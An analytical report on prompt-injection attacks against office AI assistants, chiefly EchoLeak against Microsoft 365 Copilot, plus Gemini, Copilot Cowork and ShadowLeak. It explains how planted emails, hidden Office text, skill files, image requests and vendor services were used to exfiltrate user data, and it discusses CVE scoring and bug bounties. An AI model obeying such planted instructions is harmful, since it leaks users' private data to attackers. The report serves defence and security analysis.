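Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. Their paper is a later case study by two researchers at George Washington University who had no part in Aim's work. They state that they relied on public information and did not reproduce the attack, so their table of what each defence would have stopped is best read as reasoned opinion. They call the table theoretical, but also write that some marks show full coverage "in our tests", although their section on limitations says they ran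 no experiments.

### What "zero-click" meant

The word "zero-click" comes from attacks on mobile phones, in which a message can install spyware as soon as it arrives. The EchoLeak email was not quite the same, because it did nothing until the victim used Copilot, though Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that his team had found the equivalent for AI agents.

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the victim did not have to open the email or click anything. The attack began when the victim asked Copilot about something the email mentioned. Goldman writes that Copilot scans the user's email in the background, which suggests that the attack could start by itself. In Ravia's account, however, the email reaches the model only if Copilot's search retrieves it. Copilot does index mail in advance, which may explain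 the confusion.

Aim's more careful claim is that the attack needed no *specific* behaviour from the user. That is fair if the email covers enough topics, which was the purpose of the RAG spraying described earlier. Ravia goes too far in saying that, to the team's knowledge, no user behaviour could have prevented the attack. An employee who never used Copilot was safe from it, so Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally.

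For anyone who uses Copilot, this condition offers little protection, because the email can stay in the mailbox until a question retrieves it. Suppose each question has a 2 percent chance of retrieving it and an employee asks ten questions a day. After 20 working days, the chance that at least one question has retrieved it is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that questions are independent, which real ones are not. Someone who asks only about budgets might never retrieve an email about leave.

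The official severity scores do not count the victim's question as an action. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two sets of ratings, one from Microsoft and one from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | None | None |
| Effect on confidentiality | High | High |
| Effect on integrity | Low | None |
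| Harm reaches beyond the faulty component | Yes | No |
| Score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

The two bodies disagree about how far the damage spread, but both scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction. The record for Rehberger's font leak, where the victim only typed "hi there" to Copilot, marks user interaction as required. EchoLeak's victim asked Copilot about parental leave, which is at least as much of an action as typing a greeting. If Microsoft had scored EchoLeak the same way as the font leak, the published formula would give 8.2, which is high rather than critical. Microsoft's score of 9.3 therefore depends partly on a judgement that it did not apply consistently.

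### What could leak

EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, which is the text the model was given to write its answer. According to Ravia, this included the conversation so far, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's mail, files and chats, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. In the planted text, the attacker told Copilot to choose the most sensitive item it could find there.

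This is less than everything the employee could open. If the employee asked about parental leave in a new conversation, Copilot would probably have fetched documents about leave, and the attacker might have got little more than the company's leave policy. The same question at the end of a long conversation about a planned merger would have been much more damaging. Rehberger's 2024 attack could reach further, because his planted text made Copilot search the mailbox for a message the attacker wanted. The instructions Ravia published use only what is already in the context, although Goldman's article describes Copilot as digging through internal files.

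EchoLeak broke confidentiality, though Ravia also writes that the attack completely compromised the "data integrity" of Copilot. In security, integrity means that data is correct and unaltered, and a leak doesn't alter data.

Aim showed the attack working in a proof of concept, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a "controlled research chain". Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of no victims. An assessment in the register entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists no exploitation. CISA did assess that attackers could automate the attack. This is plausible because, although finding the chain took three months of expert effort, anyone who had the finished email could have sent it to thousands of people.

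### Does "LLM scope violation" add anything?

Aim proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step, in which instructions in untrusted text make a language model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted text was the stranger's email and the trusted data was everything else in Copilot's context.

Aim presumably means that a violation occurs when outside text determines what the model does with inside data. Taken literally, the definition is too broad. It would cover every prompt that contained both an outside email and a company file, because a language model's attention mechanism weighs all the text in its context as it produces each word.

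Ravia explains the idea by comparing the email to a program with few permissions that reaches protected files by running a program with more. This is similar to Hardy's compiler, which could write to places its customer could not. Willison doesn't think this is a new pattern that needs a name, because models have never been able to take the source of their text into account.

"Scope violation" is also a narrower term than "confused deputy". When Gemini opened a window because of a calendar invitation, it was a confused deputy, but there was no scope violation because no private data was involved.

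Ravia defends the term on practical grounds. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into memory than the space set aside for it. Naming one variety, the stack overflow, helped them develop a protection that uses a marker value in memory, whose alteration reveals the overflow. Similarly, a check for scope violations could look for outside text that directs the use of inside data. It could work before any data leaves, whether the attacker meant to use a link, an image or a font.

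Users often want this combination. An employee may ask Copilot whether a supplier's emailed quotation matches the contract in the company's files, and the supplier's text then has to affect what Copilot looks for in the contract. Only the user's consent separates this from EchoLeak, and the user has given it in one loosely worded sentence. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data through web requests, also traces the problem to unclear user intent, whereas in the traditional confused deputy problem it is unclear whom the deputy serves.

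So the term identifies where a check would be useful but not how to tell a legitimate request from an attack. Aim sells such protections and therefore has a reason to want a separate category for them.

The older term also explains a part of EchoLeak that the newer one leaves out. The Teams service was a confused deputy too, and it fits Hardy's diagnosis almost exactly. It was on the browser's approved list, a privilege the attacker lacked, and it used that privilege for anyone who gave it an address. Unlike Copilot's model, the service follows fixed code, so its programmers can reliably restrict it to certain addresses.

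### Was EchoLeak the first?

Several earlier attacks used images that the browser loaded automatically, so Ravia's claim that EchoLeak is the first known zero-click AI vulnerability is hard to accept as it stands.

| Product | Reported or published | Where the planted text was | What the image request carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | April 2023 | Text that the user copied from a website and pasted into the chat | Chat data |
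| Bing Chat | April 2023 | The web page open beside the chat | A short summary of the page and the conversation |
| Google Bard | September 2023 | A Google Doc | The opening words of the conversation |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | An email the user did not need to open | Private text from Copilot's context |

Roman Samoilenko described the ChatGPT attack, which hid the leak in a one-pixel image (Willison, 2023). The Bing Chat case is more relevant because the flaw was in a Microsoft product. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that a comment or advertisement on a web page could control the chat panel. In Rehberger's demonstration, after two turns of conversation, the planted text made Bing Chat display an image whose address contained a summary and any passwords on the page. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had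 fixed it, apparently in part by introducing a Content Security Policy.

An attack on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, came even closer. A Google policy already blocked Rehberger's image, so he looked for an approved address that would accept his data, as Aim did later. He found one in Apps Script, Google's tool for writing small programs, and used it to save the stolen text in a Google Doc. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* called the image "zero click" in 2023. Google confirmed a fix one month after his report.

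By June 2024, Willison (2024) was calling a similar leak in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, another example of something people see "time and time again". Using an image to leak data without a click was therefore already a known technique, as was using the vendor's own services to get past a browser's policy.

Further down the same article, Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or severely limited what data could leave. The Bing user had opened the page, and the Bard user had brought the document into the conversation. Zenity's 2024 email reached Copilot through an ordinary question, but it leaked only a yes or no about company earnings, and the leak needed a click. Of these attacks, only EchoLeak combined an email that the victim had never opened, a routine question, and a leak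 of freely chosen text with no click.

The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper repeats the claim that EchoLeak was the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" can only mean that the target was a commercial product, since nobody is known to have used the attack on a customer.

### When the assistant can also act

Reddy and Gujral point out that an attacker could not have told Copilot to email the data, because Copilot could not send mail on its own. It could only write an answer, so every leak had to pass through something the answer displayed. Microsoft could at least concentrate its protections there.

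An agent, an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, has more ways to send data out. The simplest example is ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail for sensitive data and then visit a web address that belonged to the attacker and contained the data. The attack didn't need an image because the agent could browse the web. The request came from the service's own computers, so a Content Security Policy, which only the user's browser enforces, could not have stopped it. The user's company might also have had no record of the request.

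Microsoft's agent, Copilot Cowork, reads mail and files with the user's permissions and can send messages and run tasks on a schedule. The security company PromptArmor tested it in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report that Willison (2026) discussed on 26 May 2026. The test started from a skill, a file of reusable instructions that a user adds to the agent, often after finding it online. Five of the skill's 81 lines were planted. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork loaded the skill, collected links to the user's files and sent them to the user in a message. Opening the message passed the links to the attacker.

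The victim had to do more here than in EchoLeak, since they had to add the skill, ask for the review and open the message. But none of these steps would seem risky to an employee, and the last is just reading a message from their own assistant. PromptArmor writes that the planted text could arrive by other routes, but it describes trials only with the skill.

The attacker also got more than in EchoLeak, which copied text into a web address. These links let anyone who had them download complete files. They work much like the capabilities that Hardy proposed, though he meant those to keep the compiler within its customer's rights. Cowork already held the employee's wide rights, and the planted text made it put some of them into links that a stranger could use.

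Microsoft's documentation says that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. This exemption assumes that a message is safe if it goes to a safe recipient. Miggo's attack on Gemini exploited a similar assumption about calendar events.

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Most of the Copilot researchers did not count theirs. Five trials are too few to show that the attack always works, because one that worked only 55 percent of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in 20. Even that lower rate would be a serious problem for a company with thousands of users.

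Cowork normally chose between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more advanced Claude Opus 4.7. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same planted text worked, and more documents leaked because the model searched for recent files more thoroughly. Its greater ability helped the attacker as well as the user. Ravia had made a similar point about GPT-4, the model he says was behind Copilot. He said its skill at following complicated instructions was essential to EchoLeak.

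PromptArmor warns that scheduling could increase the risk, because a weekly review is the sort of task a user would automate. The agent would then repeat the attack with nobody watching, although the user would still have to open each message.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) suggests treating the model in such agents as an untrusted planner and requiring fixed code to approve each payment, email or web request. It assumes that planted text will sometimes control the model, so the question is whether the surrounding software then carries out what the model proposes. Cowork's permission prompt is a check of this kind, but it has an exception. Microsoft could remove the exception even if the model stayed as easy to fool, though users would then have to approve their own reminders.

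PromptArmor presents the problem as a risk in the product's design and reports no fix for it. It advises administrators to limit the damage, chiefly by giving employees access to fewer files. Administrators can also block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but employees then cannot open files from those sites in Word or Excel. Microsoft did mitigate a separate flaw in Cowork that let code escape the network restrictions on the agent's closed-off workspace. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* dates the report to 24 June 2026 and Microsoft's confirmation to 19 August.

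## Which features of the files did the attacks need?

The EchoLeak email read like ordinary office mail, and its instructions were visible to anyone who opened it. Other researchers hid their instructions in white text, speaker notes or an email's underlying code. Both approaches worked because the assistants mostly receive a file's words without the formatting that determines whether a person can see them.

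### How a file becomes text

A language model cannot open a Word file, so a program called a text extractor first copies out the words. Current Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of XML files. XML is a notation that labels each piece of content. Word stores the colour of text in a label, which an extractor typically drops, so white text on a white page comes out the same as black text. PowerPoint keeps speaker notes in a separate part of the archive, and if the extractor opens that part, it copies the notes along with the slide's text.

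Emails and web pages can also contain text in their code that never appears on the screen. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a study of hidden prompts in PDF files, gives the example of comments in a page's code, which are not displayed but remain in the raw text supplied to a model.

Extraction can also lose the position of words. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, made a slide with three text boxes in a row that read "Contractor indemnifies Client". The file listed the boxes from right to left, and each box sat a small fraction of a pixel higher than the one to its left. Extractors that followed either the file order or the exact heights produced "Client indemnifies Contractor", which puts the obligation on the wrong party.

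Some products turn each page into an image and give it to a model that can read images. That model would miss white text, as a person would, but Li estimates that this method costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text. The makers of chat assistants do not document how they extract text from uploaded files, so researchers have to infer from the assistants' answers what text reached the model.

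### Where the planted text was

The instructions appeared in quite different places across the demonstrations. In the table, "necessary" means the attack would probably have failed if the victim could see the text.

| Demonstration | Product | Where the instructions were | Would a person see them? | Was hiding necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A plain sentence in a report | Yes, on opening the report | No |
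| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An ordinary email addressed to its reader | Yes, on opening the email | No |
| Rehberger's link | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A Word file or an email | Yes, as demonstrated | No, he treats it as optional |
| Zenity's emails | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Invisible markup in an email | No | Probably not |
| Martin and Yeung, Gmail | Gemini | White text in an email | Only by selecting it | Probably not |
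| Martin and Yeung, Slides | Gemini | Speaker notes | Only in the notes area | Only to keep the slides normal |
| Logue's diagram | Microsoft 365 Copilot | White text in an Excel file | Only by selecting the cells | Probably |

Hiding the instructions matters most when the victim is looking at the file or email while asking about it. Logue's victim asked for a summary of a spreadsheet and may well have opened it first. In Figueroa's false Gmail warning attack, the victim had the email open when clicking the summary button, so hiding was practically essential. But the victim in ConfusedPilot never opened the attacker's report. Zenity's victim did not have to open the email either, so the invisible markup mainly kept the victim from noticing the instructions if they happened to read the email.

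These judgements are based on the steps of each attack. No published account describes testing the same instructions both hidden and visible on the same product, though this would be a simple experiment.

### Being found, followed and overlooked

The attacks need the search to find the planted text and the model to follow it, and some also need the user to overlook it. These three requirements depend on different features of a file, but accounts of the attacks often don't distinguish between them.

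The assistant finds a text through its topic words and title. Martin and Yeung's shared document changed the answer after they gave it a name that mentioned bananas, and Eve's title used nearly the same words as Alice's. If the index includes hidden text, an attacker could also use formatting to hide words about budgets in a file about something else, though none of the demonstrations in the table relied on this.

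Once the text reaches the model, its wording matters most, and the researchers used very different styles. Martin and Yeung imitated a system message and began with special control markers, which they found helpful but "not essential". The hidden text in Zenity Labs' earnings attack read like an apology from the user, who claimed to have given the wrong instructions and no longer wanted a summary. Aim's email sounded like a request to a colleague. Logue's spreadsheet changed Copilot's task gradually.

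RoyChowdhury and colleagues mostly worded their injected instructions as office rules. To stop Copilot from answering, they also tried one line that looked like a content filter's verdict and another that looked like an access-control status. They do not report which of these wordings worked best. All of them would work as well in black text as in white, and experiments on writing style by Ye and colleagues suggest why they work.

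The sentence's position did not matter in ConfusedPilot, but Eve's report was only a few lines long, so Copilot probably received all of it at once. If the system cuts a long file into chunks, the model might receive the figures on the first page without the instruction on the last. The attacker would probably have to repeat the instruction in each chunk, as Aim did.

Formatting mostly hides the text from the user. Reports sometimes confuse what was hidden. In Rehberger's own account on Embrace The Red, the invisible Unicode characters in his Copilot attack mainly hid the stolen email inside the link that sent it out. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods* instead describes them as a way to smuggle in the malicious prompt. Rehberger adds that an attacker could also hide the instructions, in a white font or in the same invisible characters, but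 the attack did not depend on it. Even if a filter had removed invisible characters from incoming mail, the theft would still have been possible, because Copilot itself produced the ones that hid the stolen email.

### Which hidden parts do the assistants read?

Two studies from 2026 examined which file features the attacks needed, using many files or repeated trials. Neither covers all the carriers in the table above, and only one includes Microsoft 365 Copilot.

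Li first tested ten widely used open-source extractors by placing a unique string in each part of a file that can hold text and checking which strings each tool extracted. In 19 places, at least one extractor picked up text that a person would not normally see, and in 12 places at least one missed text that a person would see. Microsoft's free extractor, markitdown, read nine kinds of invisible text in PowerPoint files, including speaker notes, hidden slides, text beyond the edge of the slide and descriptions of images.

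Li then uploaded five Office files to the web versions of Copilot and Gemini in October 2026, with the request "Summarize this file", and repeated each test ten times. Another AI model judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the answer gave the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

| How the model's text could differ from the visible file | Copilot misled | Gemini misled |
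|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a Word report claimed a security certification | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A hidden "un" turned "authorized" into "unauthorized" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A safety limit in a Word footer was missing | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| An Excel total displayed as $1,000 became 1,000,000 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Text boxes on a slide came out in the wrong order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

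The second row is the clearest evidence that both assistants read text that Word hides, because only the prefix was hidden in the second file. The first file also had a false claim in an image description, so its result doesn't show which of the two hidden places mattered.

Copilot evidently read the footer, which Microsoft's free tool markitdown skips, so Copilot probably does not rely on markitdown alone. Gemini missed the footer, so an instruction planted there would presumably not have reached it. Skipping footers is a poor safeguard, though, because Gemini also missed the maximum safe pressure for a pump, which was in the footer.

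The ten repetitions show mainly that each product handles the same file consistently. They don't show how it would handle a wide range of files, because Li used only a few documents for each attack. The planted text also consisted of false facts, with no instructions to the assistant, so the results show more about what can reach the model than about what an attacker can make it do. A hidden instruction would take the same route to the model, but Microsoft's or Google's filters might stop it, or the model might ignore it.

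Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, used an AI model to search the specification of the Office formats for places where Word, Excel or PowerPoint would show one thing and software that extracts the file's content would read another. They confirmed 21 such places. For each, they made ten files from excerpts of real financial reports and added a false figure or statement that Office did not display. They uploaded all 210 files once to each of seven web chatbots, including Gemini 3.5 but not Copilot. Depending on the chatbot, the false content was repeated for 52 to 76 percent of the files. For each of the 21 places, a given chatbot repeated the false content from either all ten files or none.

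Gemini's results on the Word files exactly matched those of two simple extraction tools. Judging by what those tools read, Gemini received text with Word's "hidden" setting, a text box placed off the page, and alternative versions of content that Word was not displaying, but not image descriptions, table descriptions or the addresses behind links. If the same was true in October, the certification claim that misled Gemini in Li's test came from the hidden text, not the image description.

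Results were more consistent for Excel files. All eight extractors that Liu and colleagues tried on spreadsheets included hidden columns in their output, and six included hidden sheets. An attacker like Logue could probably have used a hidden sheet instead of white text.

Liu and colleagues left out white text and speaker notes, the two carriers that Martin and Yeung used, because Office still displays both in some sense, the notes in their own area and the white text on the page. Li's product tests didn't cover them either. In a separate test without the products, Li gave three current models, including Gemini 4, the extracted text of 28 more files, some with white text on a white page. The models repeated the false content in all 84 answers, and in none when they got only what a person would see.

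That result suggests a newer model does not help if the text it receives is already wrong. Liu and colleagues found much the same with three Claude models of different ability. The attacks worked on all three in the same 16 of 21 places because the same software prepared their files.

The way a file enters the product matters more. Li's attacks misled Gemini in all 50 trials but Google's programming assistant, Antigravity, in only 11 of 50, because Antigravity often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. Liu and colleagues found five places from which the web version of the Chinese chatbot GLM repeated false content but its programming interface did not. Software updates can also change the result. One version of pandoc, a popular extractor, missed the off-page text box in every file, and a later version read it in every file.

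Results from uploading a file to Gemini's website are therefore weak evidence about the side panel in Google Docs, which may prepare the text differently. The same applies to a file that Copilot finds by searching SharePoint. Neither study tested Google's own file formats, or emails, which carried most of the attacks on these assistants. The evidence for white text in Gmail and speaker notes in Slides is still limited to a few demonstrations on particular days.

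### What removing hidden text would stop

A company could remove invisible text before it reaches the model. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for planted instructions in web content, includes a filter that strips hidden and off-screen elements and invisible characters but keeps visible text.

Such a filter should stop Zenity's markup and, if it also checks colours, the white text in Gmail and Excel. Speaker notes are harder to filter, because they have legitimate uses and presenters may want the assistant to read them. The filter would not stop ConfusedPilot, EchoLeak or Rehberger's email as he demonstrated it.

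Some of the attackers the filter stopped could leave their text visible instead, since their victims did not need to open the email. The filter would help most when the victim has the file open, as with Logue's spreadsheet or the false Gmail warning, because the attacker would then have to put the instructions where the user might read them.

Deciding what counts as hidden is also hard. White text is invisible on a white page but readable on a blue one, so the filter has to know the background. Li built a defence called Prism that uses the Office specification to work out what a person would see, and it correctly handled all 28 extra files. But text half a point high, far too small to read, got past its main component. Martin and Yeung had already suggested tiny text as an alternative to speaker notes.

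Software could instead flag files with hidden content for a person to check, but such content is common in ordinary files. In Li's sample of public documents, 71 percent of presentations had speaker notes and 7 percent of Word files had hidden text. The rates also vary between samples. Li found hidden sheets in 6 percent of spreadsheets, while Liu and colleagues found them in under 2 percent of a different collection and considered them rare enough to be a useful warning sign. In an organisation whose files resembled Li's sample, an alarm for hidden sheets would go off at least three times as often as expected from Liu and colleagues' figure.

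A more thorough method is to compare what a person sees with what the model receives. *CrackedPDFs* describes an earlier tool, PhantomLint, that does this for PDF files and web pages. For slides, Prism has to draw each page and read the image, which takes about 12 seconds per file. At that rate, a single machine would need about two weeks to check 100,000 presentations.

Neither tool would have objected to Eve's report. Bob would have seen exactly the sentence that Copilot received, had he opened the file.

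## How did Microsoft and Google respond?

Microsoft and Google fixed most of the data leaks that researchers reported to them, usually within about five months. But when Martin and Yeung reported that a stranger's email could make Gemini show a false password alert, Google decided not to track it as a security issue and closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

### The record

The table covers cases where the vendor's decision or the date of the fix is public.

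| Case | Reported | Fixed or closed | Vendor's classification | CVE and score | What is known of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's link, Copilot | 17 January 2024, full attack 10 February | No longer worked by 2 July 2024 | Low severity at first | None known | No details from Microsoft |
| Martin and Yeung's tests, Gemini | Date not given | Closed by 25 September 2024 | Intended behaviour | None known | No fix |
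| EchoLeak, Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025, advisory 11 June | Critical | CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 from Microsoft | Change on Microsoft's servers |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | June 2025 | By November 2025 | Accepted as a flaw | None known | Change on Google's side |
| Logue's diagram, Copilot | 15 August 2025 | By 26 September 2025 | Accepted as a flaw | None known | Diagrams lost their clickable links |
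| Rehberger's font leak, Copilot | 16 October 2025 | Fix confirmed 5 March 2026 | Information disclosure | CVE-2026-24299, 5.3 | Change on Microsoft's servers |
| Permiso's email summaries, Copilot | Early 2026 | 11 March 2026 | Accepted as a flaw | CVE-2026-26133, 7.1 | Change on Microsoft's side |
| A leak with no published attack, Copilot | Not public | Listed in May 2026 | Critical | CVE-2026-26164, 7.5 | Official fix, not described |

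Fixes for Rehberger's link, EchoLeak, GeminiJack and the font leak each took roughly four to five months. Microsoft fixed Logue's diagram attack faster, probably because removing links from one feature is a small change.

Microsoft gave no details of its fix for the first of Rehberger's two entries. For the second, his font leak, it published a CVE record in 2026, two weeks after confirming the fix, but the record contains very little.

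### What a fix on the server means for customers

Copilot and Gemini run on their vendors' servers, so Microsoft and Google can fix a flaw for all customers at once. When Microsoft published its EchoLeak advisory, it told customers that the patch was already in place and that they didn't need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek. Fixes for installed software such as Word can take longer to reach everyone, because some companies install updates months late. In the meantime, attackers can study an update to find the flaw it fixes.

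The disadvantage is that customers find out late. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finalised the patch in May. During those months, a company had no particular reason to keep Copilot away from its finance department's mail. The secrecy also protected customers, since a public warning would have told criminals where to look. But an administrator who read the advisory in June needed logs from February to check for a theft that month.

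Customers also have no version number to check. An administrator can tell whether a copy of Word is out of date by comparing its version with the one in the advisory, but the GCVE record for the font leak lists the affected version as a dash. The record describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* gives the same sentence for a different flaw, which needed no user action and which Microsoft rated critical. Someone reading the two records can't tell whether either attack started from an email, a document or a web page. Rehberger later explained this for the font leak in a talk.

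Customers could try a published attack on their own accounts, but if it fails, it is hard to tell why. The vendor may have closed the route by which the data left, or it may have updated a filter to recognise that particular wording. Rehberger faced the same uncertainty when his 2024 demonstrations stopped working, and he wrote on Embrace The Red that prompt injection was still possible.

Reddy and Gujral, relying on public reports, write that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak partly by stripping images and the less common form of Markdown link from incoming outside content. If they are right, this change blocks the notation that Aim used, but Copilot might still follow instructions in a stranger's email. That would fit with SearchLeak, in which data again left through an image a year later.

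### When Copilot flaws began to get CVE numbers

Cloud providers used to disclose flaws only when customers had to act, and security companies complained about this. TechTarget reported on a dispute over flaws that the security company Tenable had found in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Tenable said Microsoft had at first seemed to agree that the flaws were critical, then reclassified them as a "best practice recommendation" in the last days before publication. It also complained that customers were "entirely beholden to the cloud providers" for fixes.

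In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* announced that the company would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. It cited new CVE programme rules, under which a vendor should publish a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires others to act. Microsoft pointed out that severity alone is therefore enough. It tags these records "exclusively-hosted-service" so that administrators who only want to know about flaws they must fix can filter them out.

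The promise covers only flaws that Microsoft rates critical. Microsoft (2023) had introduced a severity scale for AI systems the previous August. In the November 2024 version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if, without the user doing anything, it steals that user's data or takes privileged actions in their name. Microsoft rates the same result "important" if the user has to click. If the attacker only influences what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

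On this scale, Rehberger's link would probably have been rated important, since the victim had to click it. That may explain why his account mentions no CVE, although his demonstrations stopped working at about the time Microsoft announced the new policy. EchoLeak was rated critical and got a CVE. By 2026 Microsoft was publishing more than it had promised, as the font leak got a CVE even though it had a medium score and was listed as requiring user action.

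The scale gives odd results for false answers. In Zenity's demonstration, Copilot gave a supplier's bank details with the attacker's account number. On a plain reading, this would be a content-related issue, even if the company then paid a large invoice into that account.

### What Microsoft's bounties cover

On 12 October 2023 Microsoft started a bug bounty for its AI products, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. As of spring 2026, its *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the free Copilot for home users, and since March 2025 Microsoft has told researchers to test with a personal account. The program excludes attacks on Copilot in a company's tenant, such as EchoLeak. In late 2024 Microsoft sent reports about related online services to its general Microsoft 365 bounty instead.

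Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to researchers taking part in a live hacking event. It offered up to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot in Outlook, Word, Excel, Teams, SharePoint and other applications. Researchers outside the event may be paid under a rule called "In Scope by Default", which covers any critical flaw affecting Microsoft's services if no other bounty applies, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. A flaw like EchoLeak should therefore earn a bounty. An attack like Logue's, which needed a click, is less certain to earn one because it would probably be rated important rather than critical.

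A researcher's award also depends on how Microsoft classifies the flaw. The maximum for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, was $30,000 in late 2024 and is $8,000 in the 2026 rules. Those rules offer up to $20,000 for command injection. Microsoft described EchoLeak as "AI command injection", but it is unclear whether it uses the same label when it decides on awards.

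Both sets of 2026 rules exclude injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, and answers that are merely wrong or offensive. They also exclude categories of flaw "for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". Microsoft could apply that last exclusion to nearly any prompt injection. Still, an unpaid report can lead to a fix, and Microsoft says it may then credit the researcher publicly. At its 2025 live event, Microsoft listed prompt injection among the categories that earned a bonus.

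### How Google classifies prompt injection

In October 2023, Google published its first criteria for rewarding reports of AI flaws (Google, 2023). Prompt injections qualified if the victim could not see them and they changed the victim's account or assets, but misleading output in a researcher's own session did not qualify. The same criteria were still in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in March 2025.

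Martin and Yeung's password alert fits neither description. The victim could not see the instructions, but the alert changed nothing in the account. A stranger had written the instructions, so it also wasn't a case of a user getting a chatbot to produce nonsense. Google could still have accepted the report under the rules' general clause for other valid security or abuse issues.

On 6 October 2025 Google moved AI bug reports into a separate reward programme. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google managers as admitting that the scope of the rewards "wasn't always clear". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Gmail, Drive and Calendar among the flagship products, where bugs earn the highest rewards. Prompt injections are out of scope, as are jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. Google regards both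 as content-related issues and asks people to report them through its in-product feedback tools.

Google does, however, pay for some results of attacks on Gemini. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product earns up to $20,000, and one that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000. Under these rules, the calendar invitation that deleted a meeting should qualify, but the Cancun email should not. Gavish's article of April 2026 supports this reading, since he describes the programme as rewarding researchers who discover new indirect prompt injection attacks.

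Google received over 140 reports in the first year of its AI bug bounty and paid more than $50,000 in rewards, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which Google says is similar to the rate for its other bounties. By October 2025 total rewards had passed $430,000. Most of that probably came from an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, where Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts rewards at over $400,000.

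### Is a steered summary a vulnerability?

Google told Martin and Yeung that the behaviour in Slides was already known and intended. It did not dispute that their instructions worked, so the disagreement is over whether the behaviour counts as a security flaw.

One argument for the vendors is that prompt injection exploits the way language models normally behave. A security team normally wants a defect that an engineer can repair, and one more email that steers Gemini doesn't reveal one. Google's 2025 rules for abuse reports similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often "inherent to product features". For an abuse risk, Google would keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

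Natural language also makes it harder to define a valid bug, as Google explained after the first year of its AI bounty. If its staff can't reproduce a report, they may be unable to tell whether it is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, and it is hard to decide when two are the same, which matters because the bounty pays whoever reports a flaw first. Google made these last two points about jailbreaks, but they apply equally to planted text, which an attacker can reword endlessly. Planted text can also affect other people, whereas Google noted that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session.

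The vendors can also argue that a false alert steals nothing by itself. The user still has to visit a site and type a password, as with ordinary phishing. People don't call Gmail vulnerable when a phishing email gets past its filter. Assistants warn users that their answers may be wrong, and Rehberger describes this warning as the protection vendors rely on when planted text makes an answer untrustworthy.

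But the notice, which prepares people for mistakes such as a wrong date or a misread table, doesn't prepare them for a message written by a criminal. Martin and Yeung stress that the attacker is a third party who can email a target account and make Gemini display "whatever message they want". Ordinary phishing is also a poor comparison because the side panel shows no sender.

Google's own rules support the researchers' case. SecurityWeek reports that the 2025 programme covers phishing through HTML, the code of web pages, that an attacker plants on a Google-branded site, if the site doesn't warn that users wrote the content. The planted code has to persist and affect other users, and the attack has to be convincing. So Google accepts that a stranger's message on a Google page can be a security issue even though the victim still has to be fooled. A false alert in the side panel is plain text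 and appears only when the user asks something, but those differences are unlikely to matter to someone who has just given away a password.

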